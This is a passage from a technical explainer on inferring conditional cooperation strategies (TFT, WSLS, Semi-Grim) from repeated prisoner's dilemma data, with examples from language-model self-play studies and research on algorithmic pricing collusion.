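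The result also depends on how the agents are paired. If the same agents were paired at random, the partner's move would be unrelated to the agent's type, and the pooled rates would be about (0.905, 0.905, 0.095, 0.095). The agents would no longer appear to reciprocate, but they would appear to have a strong tendency to repeat their own previous move. The same problem can arise when a language model plays a copy of itself and each copy settles on cooperation or defection at the start of each game. The pooled rates will look like repetition if the copies settle independently, and like reciprocity if something in the prompt pushes both toward the same choice.

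### Reciprocity, persistence and matching

Two kinds of dependence are now in play, one on the partner's last move and one on the agent's own. Han and colleagues separate them by turning the four response rates into three contrasts:

- Reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]
- Persistence = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)]
- Matching = ½[(p_CC + p_DD) − (p_CD + p_DC)]

Reciprocity measures how much more often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, giving equal weight to rounds that follow the agent's own cooperation and rounds that follow its own defection. Persistence measures the same difference for the agent's own last move, giving equal weight to the partner's two moves. Matching measures how much more often the agent cooperates after both players made the same move than after they made different moves.

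| Strategy or data | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC or AllD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| WSLS | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger (memory-one) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semi-Grim (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agent that repeats itself 90% of the time | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| AllC and AllD pairs, pooled | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

WSLS scores zero on reciprocity even though it responds to its partner. An agent's response to its partner after its own cooperation is p_CC − p_CD, which equals reciprocity plus matching. Its response after its own defection is p_DC − p_DD, which equals reciprocity minus matching. For WSLS these differences are +1 and −1, because it responds to its partner's cooperation by cooperating in the first case and defecting in the second. Reciprocity is the average of the two, so they cancel. To tell whether an agent ignores its partner, an observer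 should look at the two differences separately.

Some researchers compare CD with DC instead, on the idea that a reciprocal player should cooperate less after being exploited than after exploiting its partner. Subtracting the reciprocity contrast from the persistence contrast shows what this comparison measures:

½[(p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD) − (p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD)] = ½[2p_CD − 2p_DC] = p_CD − p_DC.

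The terms for CC and DD cancel, so p_CD − p_DC always equals persistence minus reciprocity. It can be positive even for an agent that clearly cooperates more after its partner cooperates, if the agent's tendency to repeat its own last move is stronger.

### Five language models

Han and colleagues calculated the contrasts for five language models from 200,000 decisions in 10,000 self-play games.

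| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | p_CD − p_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.172 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.053 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.020 | 0.404 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.007 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 | 0.749 | −0.085 | 0.844 |

Persistence is larger than reciprocity for all five models, and the researchers conclude that each model's moves depend more on its own past actions than on its partner's. The difference is small for Claude, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.092 when they resampled whole sets of games matched across payoff scales.

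The last column, p_DC − p_CD, is positive for every model. Someone who treated it as a measure of reciprocity would conclude that all five models respond to their partners in the wrong direction, but the reciprocity contrast is positive for four of them. Han and colleagues say this mistake is common in the literature.

According to the matching column, when Claude has just cooperated, its chance of cooperating again is 0.415 higher if its partner also cooperated than if its partner defected. When Claude has just defected, the difference is only 0.071. For Grok, the two differences are almost equal, at 0.196 and 0.182.

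The researchers used every combination of personas equally often, so the two players' personas were independent, as in the random pairing above. The persistence column is harder to interpret because it pools the two personas, under which Qwen3 cooperated in 7.2% and 79.8% of rounds. If Qwen3 had cooperated at its persona's average rate regardless of its previous move, the pooled cooperation rate would still be 0.738 after its own cooperation and 0.202 after its own defection. The difference, a persistence of 0.536, is more than two-thirds of the measured 0.749.

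Other evidence suggests that much of the persistence comes from fixed behaviour within games. Grok made the same move in all ten rounds in 59.8% of its records, about the same share as Qwen3, and these two models have the highest persistence. Claude did so in only 8.6%. An agent that makes the same move throughout a game might tend to repeat its previous move, or it might have settled on AllC or AllD at the start, and both would produce the same contrast. Han and colleagues call the contrasts descriptive and do not claim to have found what causes the models to cooperate.

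### Breitmoser's claim of cooperation without reciprocity

In the 2015 version of his paper, published in the *American Economic Review*, Breitmoser argued that Semi-Grim describes how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both on average and individually. The comparison between CD and DC is central to this claim. He calls a strategy non-reciprocal if p_CD = p_DC.

The 2013 working paper derives this equality from a theory of noisy choice. In this theory, both players follow the same memory-one strategy, and each is more likely to cooperate the more it expects to gain from cooperating. In any state, the expected gain depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate in the next round. People cooperate more after CC than after DD, so the theory implies that this gain rises with the partner's probability of cooperating.

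Now suppose that p_DC were higher than p_CD, as in TFT. An exploited player's partner, who is in DC, would then be more likely to cooperate than an exploiter's partner, who is in CD. The exploited player would therefore have more to gain from cooperating and would cooperate more often, making p_CD higher than p_DC, which contradicts the assumption. The opposite assumption also leads to a contradiction, so the two probabilities must be equal.

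Breitmoser tested the prediction on the second halves of four experiments with 18 treatments in total, one of which had too little cooperation to analyse. In regressions that allow for differences between people, he could not reject p_CD = p_DC at the 1% level in 13 of the other 17 treatments. In the remaining four, all from the same experiment, people cooperated 11 to 22 percentage points more often after DC than after CD.

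Failing to reject equality does not show that the two probabilities are equal. In the same regressions, the estimate is higher for DC than for CD in 16 of the 17 treatments, by about eight points on average, which is the direction TFT predicts. But when Breitmoser first calculated each person's rates and then averaged them, neither state was consistently higher, and he rejected equality in only one treatment. The two probabilities seem close, but the data don't rule out a modest tendency towards TFT.

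An average of this kind could also hide very different individuals, so Breitmoser estimated a mixture of six types:

- a constant probability of cooperating
- a generalised grim trigger, (1, α, α, α)
- a generalised TFT, (1, 0, α, 0)
- a generalised WSLS, (1, 0, 0, α)
- a type that can forgive exploitation, (1, α, 0, 0)
- Semi-Grim, (1, α, α, 0).

He estimated each type's α from the data, with a minimum of 0.5 for the generalised TFT, the generalised WSLS and the forgiving type. Semi-Grim made up at least half the population in 15 of the 18 treatments and at least 80% in 12. When he replaced the types with specific equilibrium strategies and ordinary TFT, TFT had a share above zero in only five treatments, and never more than 20%.

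This is good evidence against a population of several sharply different types, but weaker evidence that each person cooperates equally often after CD and DC, because no type on the list has two different intermediate probabilities. Romero and Rosokha's typical randomiser cooperated after 25% of CD rounds and 60% of DC rounds. Generalised TFT would fit that person poorly, because it allows cooperation after CD only as an error. If the person visited both states equally often, Semi-Grim with α at about 0.43 would fit better, so the estimation would tend to classify a clearly asymmetric player as Semi-Grim.

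Even if every person played Semi-Grim exactly, calling them non-reciprocal would rely on Breitmoser's definition. By the identity above, p_CD = p_DC means that reciprocity and persistence are equal, not that reciprocity is zero. With the average rates of (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), both are 0.4. A partner's cooperation raises the player's chance of cooperating by 60 percentage points after the player's own cooperation and by 20 after the player's own defection. Semi-Grim responds only to the number of defections in the last round, regardless of who defected.

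For someone choosing how to treat a Semi-Grim player, how it responds matters more than whether it is called reciprocal. The player would cooperate in 75% of rounds against AllC and in 12.5% against AllD, so a partner can get more cooperation from it by cooperating. Semi-Grim is reciprocal if reciprocity means that a partner's cooperation makes the player more likely to cooperate, but not if it means that the player reduces its cooperation more after the partner's defections than after its own.

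The pooled AllC and AllD agents have similar rates, but a partner can't influence what they do. That population would cooperate in 50% of rounds against either AllC or AllD. This explanation is implausible for people who meet at random, because random pairing of unconditional players makes p_CD nearly as high as p_CC. It is much more plausible for trained agents in self-play.

### Causes that both players share

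Pooling AllC and AllD pairs is one example of a more general problem. Suppose something that both players share sets the probability p that each of them cooperates, and their moves are otherwise independent. If p varies between games, or changes slowly within them, the pooled rates are

- p_CC = E[p³] / E[p²]
- p_CD = p_DC = E[p²(1 − p)] / E[p(1 − p)]
- p_DD = E[p(1 − p)²] / E[(1 − p)²],

where E is the average over all the values of p in the data. The more cooperation there was in the last round, the more likely it is that p is high, so

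p_CC ≥ p_CD = p_DC ≥ p_DD.

Any shared cause of this kind produces this ordering, which is also Semi-Grim's ordering. An observer who sees equal cooperation rates after CD and DC in self-play data should therefore suspect a shared cause before concluding that the agents play Semi-Grim.

A time trend can make players look reciprocal when they aren't. Suppose both players start a long game by always cooperating, and their probability of cooperating falls steadily to zero by the end, regardless of what the other does. Over the whole game, their cooperation rates after CC, CD, DC and DD are 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, which give a reciprocity contrast of 0.25. Estimating each agent separately doesn't help, because every agent follows the trend. The observer has to compare responses in the same round across many games, because the probability of cooperating in a given round is the same in every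 game.

The players can also share a setting. In Han and colleagues' games, both copies of a model always saw the same payoffs and prompt language. Grok cooperated in 27% of rounds at one payoff scale and in 91% at another. If Grok had made every move independently at those rates, pooling equal numbers of games from the two scales would give conditional cooperation rates of about (0.86, 0.46, 0.46, 0.28) and a reciprocity contrast of 0.29, higher than the 0.189 in its actual results.

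The figures for each model appear to combine all of its games, so some or all of the positive reciprocity could come from differences between scales and languages. The researchers also calculated the contrasts separately for each combination of model, scale and language. This removes that source of error, so the separate estimates are better for judging whether a model responds to its partner. In these estimates, persistence was still larger than reciprocity on average for every model.

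Learning can produce the same pattern in logs from training. Two agents that learn separately may start to change their behaviour together, because each agent's payoffs depend on what the other is trying at the time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It can lead to long periods of mutual cooperation even if neither agent has a strategy that rewards cooperation.

*Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) analyses Q-learners that cannot condition on past play. Each agent stores only its estimated payoffs from C and D, and after each round updates the estimate for the move it made. Dolgopolov proved that, as experimentation becomes rare, a pair settles into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If the agents experiment at a rate that doesn't depend on their estimates, the outcome is always mutual defection. If they follow the logit rule,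 under which they are less likely to try a move the lower its estimated payoff, they can end up cooperating.

With the payoffs used here, the total expected loss is 2 both for leaving mutual defection and for taking the first step away from mutual cooperation. In mutual defection, each agent's estimate is 1 for D and can be as low as 0 for C. To leave, both agents have to try C in the same round, and each expects to lose 1. In mutual cooperation, the estimates are 3 for C and 1 for D. Only one agent has to try D to take the first step away, but it expects to lose 2.

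If the learning rate α is above 1/3 and both agents try C at the same time, both estimates rise from 0 to 3α, which is more than 1, so both agents keep cooperating. Either mutual cooperation or mutual defection can then persist in the long run. If α is below 1/3, the agents must try C together several times in a row before they keep cooperating, and they end up defecting. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 makes the agents less likely to stop cooperating, and by Dolgopolov's formula the pair then ends up cooperating whenever α is above about 0.13.

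During training, such a pair can spend long periods in CC and long periods in DD, so the partner's last move would predict the agent's next one well. But a frozen agent has only one preferred move, so it plays AllC or AllD. The partner influences the agent during training, but slowly. With the reward at 4 and α = 0.2, a cooperating agent's estimate for C would fall below its estimate for D only after the partner defected seven times in a row. This influence comes from the learning rule, so it is absent from the frozen policy.

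### Sorting language models by two rates

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the April 2026 study that tests models against scripted strategies, sorts models into types by their two conditional cooperation rates. It calls the rate after a partner's cooperation "reciprocation" and the rate after a partner's defection "forgiveness".

| Type | Model | After cooperation | After defection |
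|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Strict reciprocator | GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The rates combine all of a model's opponents and several cooperation games. Some of the scripted opponents, including TFT and grim trigger, respond to the model's moves, which allows the first confound. In ten-round games against TFT, a model that cooperated throughout half its games and defected throughout the other half would cooperate after 90% of its partner's cooperative moves and after none of its partner's defections. It would look like a near-perfect reciprocator even though it never responded to its partner's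 moves.

That explanation can't apply to Claude Opus 4.6, which opened with cooperation in at least 99% of its games. Its later defections must have come from something during the games, most likely a response to the partner. The announced final round also contributes, because the model cooperated in only 57% of final rounds. Other researchers can run a stronger test on the public data by using only the games against AllC, AllD and the random player, whose moves don't depend on the model's.

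The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders has much less support. TFT and grim trigger both defect after a partner's defection, so both have zero "forgiveness" by this measure. They differ in whether the agent returns to cooperation once its partner does, which p_DC measures. The cooperation rate after a partner's cooperation combines p_DC with p_CC, so a lower rate could indicate grim trigger or an agent that sometimes defects after mutual cooperation. Against AllC and AllD, whose moves never change, TFT and grim trigger have identical rates.

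The boundary between these two types is also inconsistent. The study describes grudge-holders as forgiving less than 3% of defections, but GPT-4.1, which it calls a strict reciprocator, forgives only 1.5%, less than Gemini 3 Pro does. Sampling error also matters, since the number of cooperation games per model ranges from 56 to 616 and the frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once. If a model played 56 ten-round games and half of its responses followed a defection, a forgiveness rate of 4% would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, even with independent responses.

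The endgame can also lower the other rate, just as GPT-5's last-round defection lowered its estimated p_CC. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the announced final round, so its rate of 77.5% understates its willingness to reciprocate in earlier rounds.

"Unconditional defector" reasonably describes how GPT-5 Nano played, but the two rates don't establish that its strategy is unconditional. An agent that has just defected can only be in DC or DD, so a model that nearly always defects shows almost nothing about how it responds to CC. Such a model could have the four responses of grim trigger, like some of Kasberger and colleagues' agents, and the experimenter would have to get it into CC to find out.

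The anti-reciprocal label for Llama 3.3 70B needs similar caution. According to the study, the pattern matches no equilibrium strategy or known heuristic, but WSLS can produce it. If a WSLS player opens with defection against AllC, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. Against AllD, it alternates between defecting and cooperating. In ten-round games, it would therefore cooperate after none of AllC's moves and after five of AllD's first nine moves. Llama may not play anything like WSLS. When Pal and colleagues asked the same model for its response to each last-round state, they found a generous form of TFT. But its higher cooperation rate after defection could reflect the opponents and states it faced rather than a tendency to reward defection.

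## Changing the partner's move to test for a response

Conditional cooperation rates are confounded when something else, such as the agent's own earlier moves or a shared prompt, affects both the partner's move and the agent's next one. An observer can prevent this by choosing the partner's move with a coin flip. Nothing in the game affects the flip, so the rounds leading up to a cooperative move are, on average, like those leading up to a defection. If the agent still cooperates more often after its partner cooperates, the partner's move must be the reason.

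An agent shows contingent reciprocity if its partner's cooperation makes it more likely to cooperate than the partner's defection would have, with the rest of the history unchanged. A single round shows the agent's response to only one of these moves, but randomizing the partner's moves lets the observer estimate the average difference between the two responses.

### Four ways to change the partner's move

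The simplest procedure is to play the agent against a partner that chooses each move by coin flip. The observer only has to supply the partner's moves, so this works even with a commercial language model. Every round gives a new comparison, but averaging over all of them would hide a WSLS agent's response, so the observer should still separate the rounds by the agent's own last move.

In a forced deviation, the observer lets two players settle into steady play, makes one of them play the opposite move for one round, then lets both follow their own policies again. The observer compares the result with the same game left undisturbed. If both players are deterministic, one run with the deviation and one without are enough. Otherwise the observer needs many runs of each from the same history.

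The next few rounds depend on both the agent and its partner. The table shows the agent's next four moves when its partner defects once after a long period of mutual cooperation.

| Agent's strategy | Partner is a copy of the agent | Partner cooperates from then on |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | C C C C | C C C C |
| TFT | D C D C | D C C C |
| Grim trigger | D D D D | D D D D |
| WSLS | D C C C | D D D D |
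| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C | C C C C |

If the agent responds to a single forced defection by defecting once and then returning to cooperation, it is behaving like TFT if its partner is the steady cooperator, but like WSLS if its partner is a copy of itself. A single defection also does not trigger a response from tit-for-two-tats, so the observer would need to force two in a row to see one.

In a replay, the observer records a partner's moves in one game and plays them back in another, whatever the agent does. This keeps the patterns in a real partner's moves, which random moves lack, but removes the partner's reactions. For example, an agent that repeats its own last move 90% of the time seems to reciprocate when it plays against TFT, because TFT copies it. Against moves recorded in a different game, it would cooperate about half the time, whether the partner's last move was to cooperate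 or defect. The recording has to come from a different game because a deterministic agent that faced the same moves again would repeat the original game.

The observer has to assign many recordings at random and compare the agent's moves in the same round across them, because replay alone doesn't remove a time trend that the agent and the recorded partner share. A difference then shows that the agent responds to its partner, but not which move mattered, because recordings that differ in one round usually differ in others too.

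The last procedure most closely matches the definition of contingent reciprocity. An observer who can query the policy writes two histories that differ in one partner move and compares the agent's responses. This requires comparing two rows of a Q-table, or sending each of two prompts to a language model many times. The rest of the prompt must match the changed move. If the agent cooperated in the edited round, changing the partner's move from C to D cuts the agent's payoff from 3 to 0, so any running total in the prompt must fall by 3.

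The result of a test applies only to the history the observer chose. Tit-for-two-tats responds to a change in the partner's last move if the partner defected in the round before, but not if it cooperated. Grim trigger ignores the change if either player defected earlier. It is therefore better to take many histories from real games and change one move in each. A query gives only the agent's next move, so the observer has to continue the game from both the original and the edited history to see how long a response lasts.

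### Analysing 400 random moves

Suppose an agent cooperates 150 times after 200 random cooperations by its partner, and 130 times after 200 random defections. Its cooperation rates are 0.75 and 0.65, and the difference is 0.10. If the responses are independent, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.65 × 0.35/200) ≈ 0.046,

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19. The agent probably responds to its partner, but the effect could be anything from negligible to almost a fifth.

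Rounds within a game are rarely independent, and how much that matters depends on how the observer chose the partner's moves. If a new coin flip decided the partner's move in each round, the agent's habits affect both groups equally. To check the result, the observer can keep the agent's recorded moves, redraw all the coin flips thousands of times and recalculate the difference each time. An agent that ignored its partner would have made the same moves whatever the coin did, so the redraws show how large a difference chance alone can produce. In this example, only about 3% of redraws would give a difference of 0.10 or more in either direction, however strongly the agent's moves depend on each other.

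The result is much weaker if the observer flipped one coin per game and had the partner cooperate or defect throughout. If the 400 responses came from 20 games of 20 responses each, and responses in the same game have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large. The standard error rises to 0.10, which is as large as the difference.

Even with a fresh flip every round, the agent may respond in some games and not in others. A language model that plays TFT in one conversation out of ten, and otherwise cooperates 72% of the time whatever its partner does, would produce the same rates of 0.75 and 0.65. The redrawing test can show that the model responded in the games the observer collected. But with only 20 games, the standard error for its average response in future games is about 0.08, and about one study in eight would contain no TFT game. An observer who wants to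 predict future games should therefore resample whole games.

All these calculations look only at the agent's next move, so they can miss the responses of some agents that react later. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) describes a strategy called "2-step copy", which copies the partner's move from two rounds ago. If the partner chooses each move by coin flip, the partner's last move has no effect on the agent's next move, even though the agent will copy it one round later.

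Graded responses are harder to detect. The agent described earlier moves its cooperation probability a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0 after each of its partner's moves. A single partner move has an effect of only 0.10 in the next round, and the effect shrinks by a tenth each round after that, but the effects add up to 1, the same total as for TFT. In 400 rounds against a coin-flipper, the first effect is only two standard errors from zero. The first ten effects give clearer evidence because they add up to 0.65, with a standard error of just under 0.2. If an agent responds only in the next round, though, the extra nine rounds add only noise. The observer should decide how many rounds to include before looking at the data.

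A lasting change to the partner's play can also reveal slow responses. In games played by language models, Singh and colleagues replaced the partner's whole strategy partway through. They report that their best model took 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch and people took 5.4. But only ten people took part, and in the paper's introduction they say instead that models adapt more slowly than people. A lasting switch also changes many of the partner's moves at once, so we cannot tell which of them the agent responded to.

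### Forced price cuts

The best-known forced deviations come from research on pricing algorithms. Two algorithms that keep prices high resemble two players that keep cooperating, and their prices alone don't show why neither undercuts the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning algorithms to set prices for two competing firms. Each algorithm had 15 prices to choose from and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. Training stopped once neither algorithm's learned strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the pairs then earned 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn compared with normal competition.

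The researchers could read every strategy directly, but each one lists a price for each of 225 possible pairs of past prices, and the lists differed widely between pairs of algorithms. So they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, usually to the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both algorithms followed their learned strategies from the next period on.

The rival cut its own price in response, and prices returned to their earlier level, usually after five to seven periods. The algorithm that deviated ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. For example, when both algorithms had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to 1.54, and the deviating algorithm lost 3–4% of its discounted profits. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

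The rival's first response can only be a reaction to the price cut, because the rival's own previous price is the same as it would have been without the intervention. Later responses are harder to interpret because both firms' past prices have changed by then. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions. Such an algorithm punishes itself for its own price cuts. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, some of the price war after the first response could therefore come from the deviating algorithm reacting to its own cut.

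### Whether the response is a learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues interpret the price war as a punishment that keeps prices high. Their main evidence that prices were not simply drifting back to a resting point comes from small price cuts. When they forced one firm to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, its rival went to about 1.54, and the deviating firm also cut its price further, to just above its rival's. If prices were only drifting back, they would not have moved further away first.

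Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) dispute this reading in *Artificial Collusion*, arguing that non-collusive strategies can generate the same price pattern. They also trained Q-learners on a two-price version of the market, which is a prisoner's dilemma, so they could identify the strategies. In 41% of runs, both players ended with WSLS, and in 2.4% both ended with grim trigger. They count these two strategies as collusive because each cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after the partner's defection. Another 3.6% of runs ended with two AllD players, and the remaining 53% ended with pairs of strategies that were not best replies to each other.

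Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that a forced price rise also sets off a price war. A firm that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. They also found that algorithms can settle on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and punish deviations from those outcomes too.

A related objection is that seeming collusion could result from imperfect exploration instead of sophistication, as Abada and Lambin (2020) argued in a study of battery operators. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) gives further evidence that algorithms which explore too little can reach such outcomes. On this view, prices may stay high because the algorithms haven't learned that they could earn more by undercutting each other.

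Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to both objections in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023). They agreed that some high prices are "spurious", meaning that the algorithms are missing a chance to earn more. In a simpler market with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, they trained algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish anyone. Algorithms that began with unrealistically high estimates for every price, and explored only as those estimates fell, settled on prices well above cost. Algorithms that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest profitable price available. When algorithms had one period of memory, random exploration led to high prices only if they put enough weight on future profits.

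Forced price cuts distinguished the cases. Algorithms that had reached high prices through random exploration punished the cuts, but those with spurious high prices, which had no memory or almost no concern for the future, did not. So the test can find no punishment even when prices are high.

Calvano and colleagues reply to Epivent and Lambin that punishing a price rise is still compatible with collusion, since grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price. WSLS similarly defects after both CD and DC. But Calvano and colleagues also call it "puzzling" that trial and error would lead algorithms to punish a rival for charging more.

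The low prices may be left over from early training, which would make them less puzzling. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a rival that chooses at random is 1.58. After a forced cut in the 2020 experiment, the rival mostly chose a price between about 1.5 and 1.6, whether the firms had been charging 1.66 or 1.89. Most of the random exploration happened early in training, so the agents may have kept responses to many rarely visited price pairs that suited a rival that was still exploring. If so, a forced price rise would lead to the same low prices as a cut.

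This would also weaken another argument for learned punishment. The 2020 paper reports a correlation of 0.76 between the rival's percentage price cut and the firms' profits. If the rival always drops its price to about 1.55, the percentage cut is automatically larger when prices, and therefore profits, started higher.

Leftover low prices would still make undercutting unprofitable, so they could help keep prices high even if the algorithms never learned them as a punishment. The response itself matters most for predicting how an algorithm will respond to a new rival, and the forced deviations establish it well. Whether the algorithm learned the response because it deters rivals is a separate question about training. A researcher could test this by retraining the algorithms with more exploration of the rarely visited prices and checking whether they still respond this way.

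### Language models with generous and extortionate partners

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (May 2026) instead changed the partner's whole strategy from game to game. They tested five open language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds, with the payoffs used here, against each of four zero-determinant partners. Two partners were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and opened with defection. The other two were generous: they opened with cooperation, always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after it defected.

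The researchers calculated two measures for each model. Regime discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with the generous partners minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The conditional cooperation drop is p_CC − p_CD, or how much less often the model cooperates after its partner exploits it than after mutual cooperation. The table also shows the values that four familiar strategies would produce in the same games.

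| Player | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| AllC | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 0.89 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 0.97 | 1 |
| WSLS | 0.61 | 1 |

The first three models in the table are "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their partners, though to very different degrees, while the other two show "passive compliance" that leaves them open to exploitation.

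The experimenters chose each partner, so a reliable difference between the two kinds of game shows that the partner's moves affected the model, but not which moves mattered. An agent that cooperated in round 1 and then repeated its partner's opening move for the rest of the game would score 0.97, the same as grim trigger, despite ignoring everything its partner did after the first round. The size of the difference is also a poor measure of responsiveness, because these partners react to the agent and one defection can lead to many more. WSLS scores well below TFT, although the previous round fully determines both strategies' moves.

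Small differences could also be due to chance. With 100 games against each kind of partner, the difference would have a standard error of 0.07 if a model cooperated throughout half its games and defected throughout the other half. That is as large as Gemma's score, and Llama's −0.12 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

The cooperation drop controls for the agent's own last move but not for differences between games. An agent that decides at random before each game to cooperate in either 95% or 5% of rounds, whatever its partner does, would have a discrimination score of zero but a cooperation drop of about 0.18 once the observer pools its games. Gemma's drop of 0.14 is therefore weak evidence that it responds to its partner's moves.

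Passive compliance doesn't describe Llama's results very well. An agent that cooperated regardless of what its partner did would score zero on both measures. Llama cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, so it seems to have responded to its partner's moves, though in the unexpected direction.

Jung and colleagues also tested a short reminder that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total score. Qwen3's discrimination score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while Llama's barely changed. The rise looks larger in their summary table because the table compares Qwen3's 0.80 with 0.29, the average for all three reasoning models.

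These games could support a cleaner test than either measure because the partners randomise with known probabilities. After mutual cooperation, for example, the stronger extortionist cooperates again with probability 0.692, and nothing else in the game affects that draw. An observer could use only the rounds with such a draw and compare the model's next move after the partner cooperates with its next move after the partner defects, as with a partner that flips a coin. The extortionists randomise only after the model has cooperated, and the generous partners only after it has defected, so together they allow the test after either move by the model.

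### When a random partner is the wrong test

A coin-flipper may be unlike any partner the agent met in training. Two agents that trained together until they cooperated steadily will rarely have faced defections late in training, so their responses to one may be left over from early exploration, like the low prices in the pricing experiments. An observer using a coin-flipper would measure those responses correctly, but they could be a poor guide to how the agent behaves with familiar partners. A coin-flipper also rarely cooperates for long, so the observer will learn almost nothing about how an agent with a long memory responds to the first defection after long cooperation.

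A bigger problem is that the agent may work out what kind of partner it has. Jung and colleagues quote Qwen3's written reasoning from round 14 of one game. The model estimated that its partner cooperated about half the time, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points on average and cooperating only 1.5, and chose to defect. Its partner responded to its moves, so the calculation left out how defecting would affect later rounds. Against a partner that chose by coin flip, the same calculation would be correct in every round. An agent that reasoned this way would defect whether the partner had just cooperated or defected, and the observer would measure no response, even if the agent would reciprocate with a partner it believed it could influence.

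The TFT partner that flips some of its moves at random reduces both problems. The analysis should use only rounds in which the partner would have cooperated without a flip, and compare the agent's responses to cooperation with its responses to defections caused by flips. If the partner flips 20% of its moves, 1,000 such rounds contain about 800 cooperations and 200 defections. When the agent's cooperation rates are near 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 0.036, compared with 0.029 for 1,000 rounds against a coin-flipper. Flipping only 5% of moves makes the partner more natural but raises the standard error to about 0.07.

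If the agent responds to this partner's random defections but not to a coin-flipper's, its play probably depends on whether its partner can be influenced. A single pair of cooperation rates would then not describe its play with both partners.

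## Checking the inferred strategy before relying on it

A fitted strategy can match every recorded game and still misdescribe the agent. The four checks below help catch this. It makes sense to run them in order, because the first needs no data from the agent and can show that the planned games are too short to be worth collecting.

### Recovering known strategies

Kasberger and colleagues could compare SFEM's estimates with the agents' Q-tables, but most observers don't have Q-tables to check against. They can instead simulate agents whose strategies they know, apply the same games and analysis, and count how often the method identifies the right strategy. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend doing this before running an experiment. For the prisoner's dilemma, Ross, Fikes and colleagues (2024) provide an R package,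 IPDToolkit, that simulates play between chosen strategies and can also fit real data.

With three strategies and a coin-flipping partner, the recovery rates can be calculated exactly. Suppose each agent plays one game, opens with cooperation, and then plays the opposite of its intended move 5% of the time. Grim trigger is the memory-one version. The method picks the strategy with the fewest mismatches and splits ties evenly. The table shows the percentage of agents that receive each label.

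| True strategy | TFT (5 rounds) | Grim (5 rounds) | WSLS (5 rounds) | TFT (10 rounds) | Grim (10 rounds) | WSLS (10 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 77 | 16 | 7 | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 17 | 66 | 17 | 4 | 91 | 4 |
| WSLS | 7 | 16 | 77 | 1 | 3 | 96 |

These three strategies differ only in their responses to DC and DD, so the method can't distinguish them until the agent defects. Five rounds often contain only one or two responses to DC or DD.

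The choice of partner matters as much as the number of rounds. If the same agents played ten rounds against copies of themselves, in 44% of games neither player would tremble before the last round. All three strategies would fit those games equally well, so no method could label more than 71% of agents correctly on average, compared with over 90% against the coin-flipper.

A table like this can give either the probability that data from model X are best fitted by model Y or the probability that data best fitted by Y came from X. *The value of confidence*, a study of how people learn without feedback, reports both. The observer of a real agent needs the second, which depends on how common each strategy is. Suppose that 10% of a population plays grim trigger and the rest is split equally between TFT and WSLS. Only 32% of the agents labelled grim trigger after five rounds would be playing it,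 compared with 75% after ten rounds.

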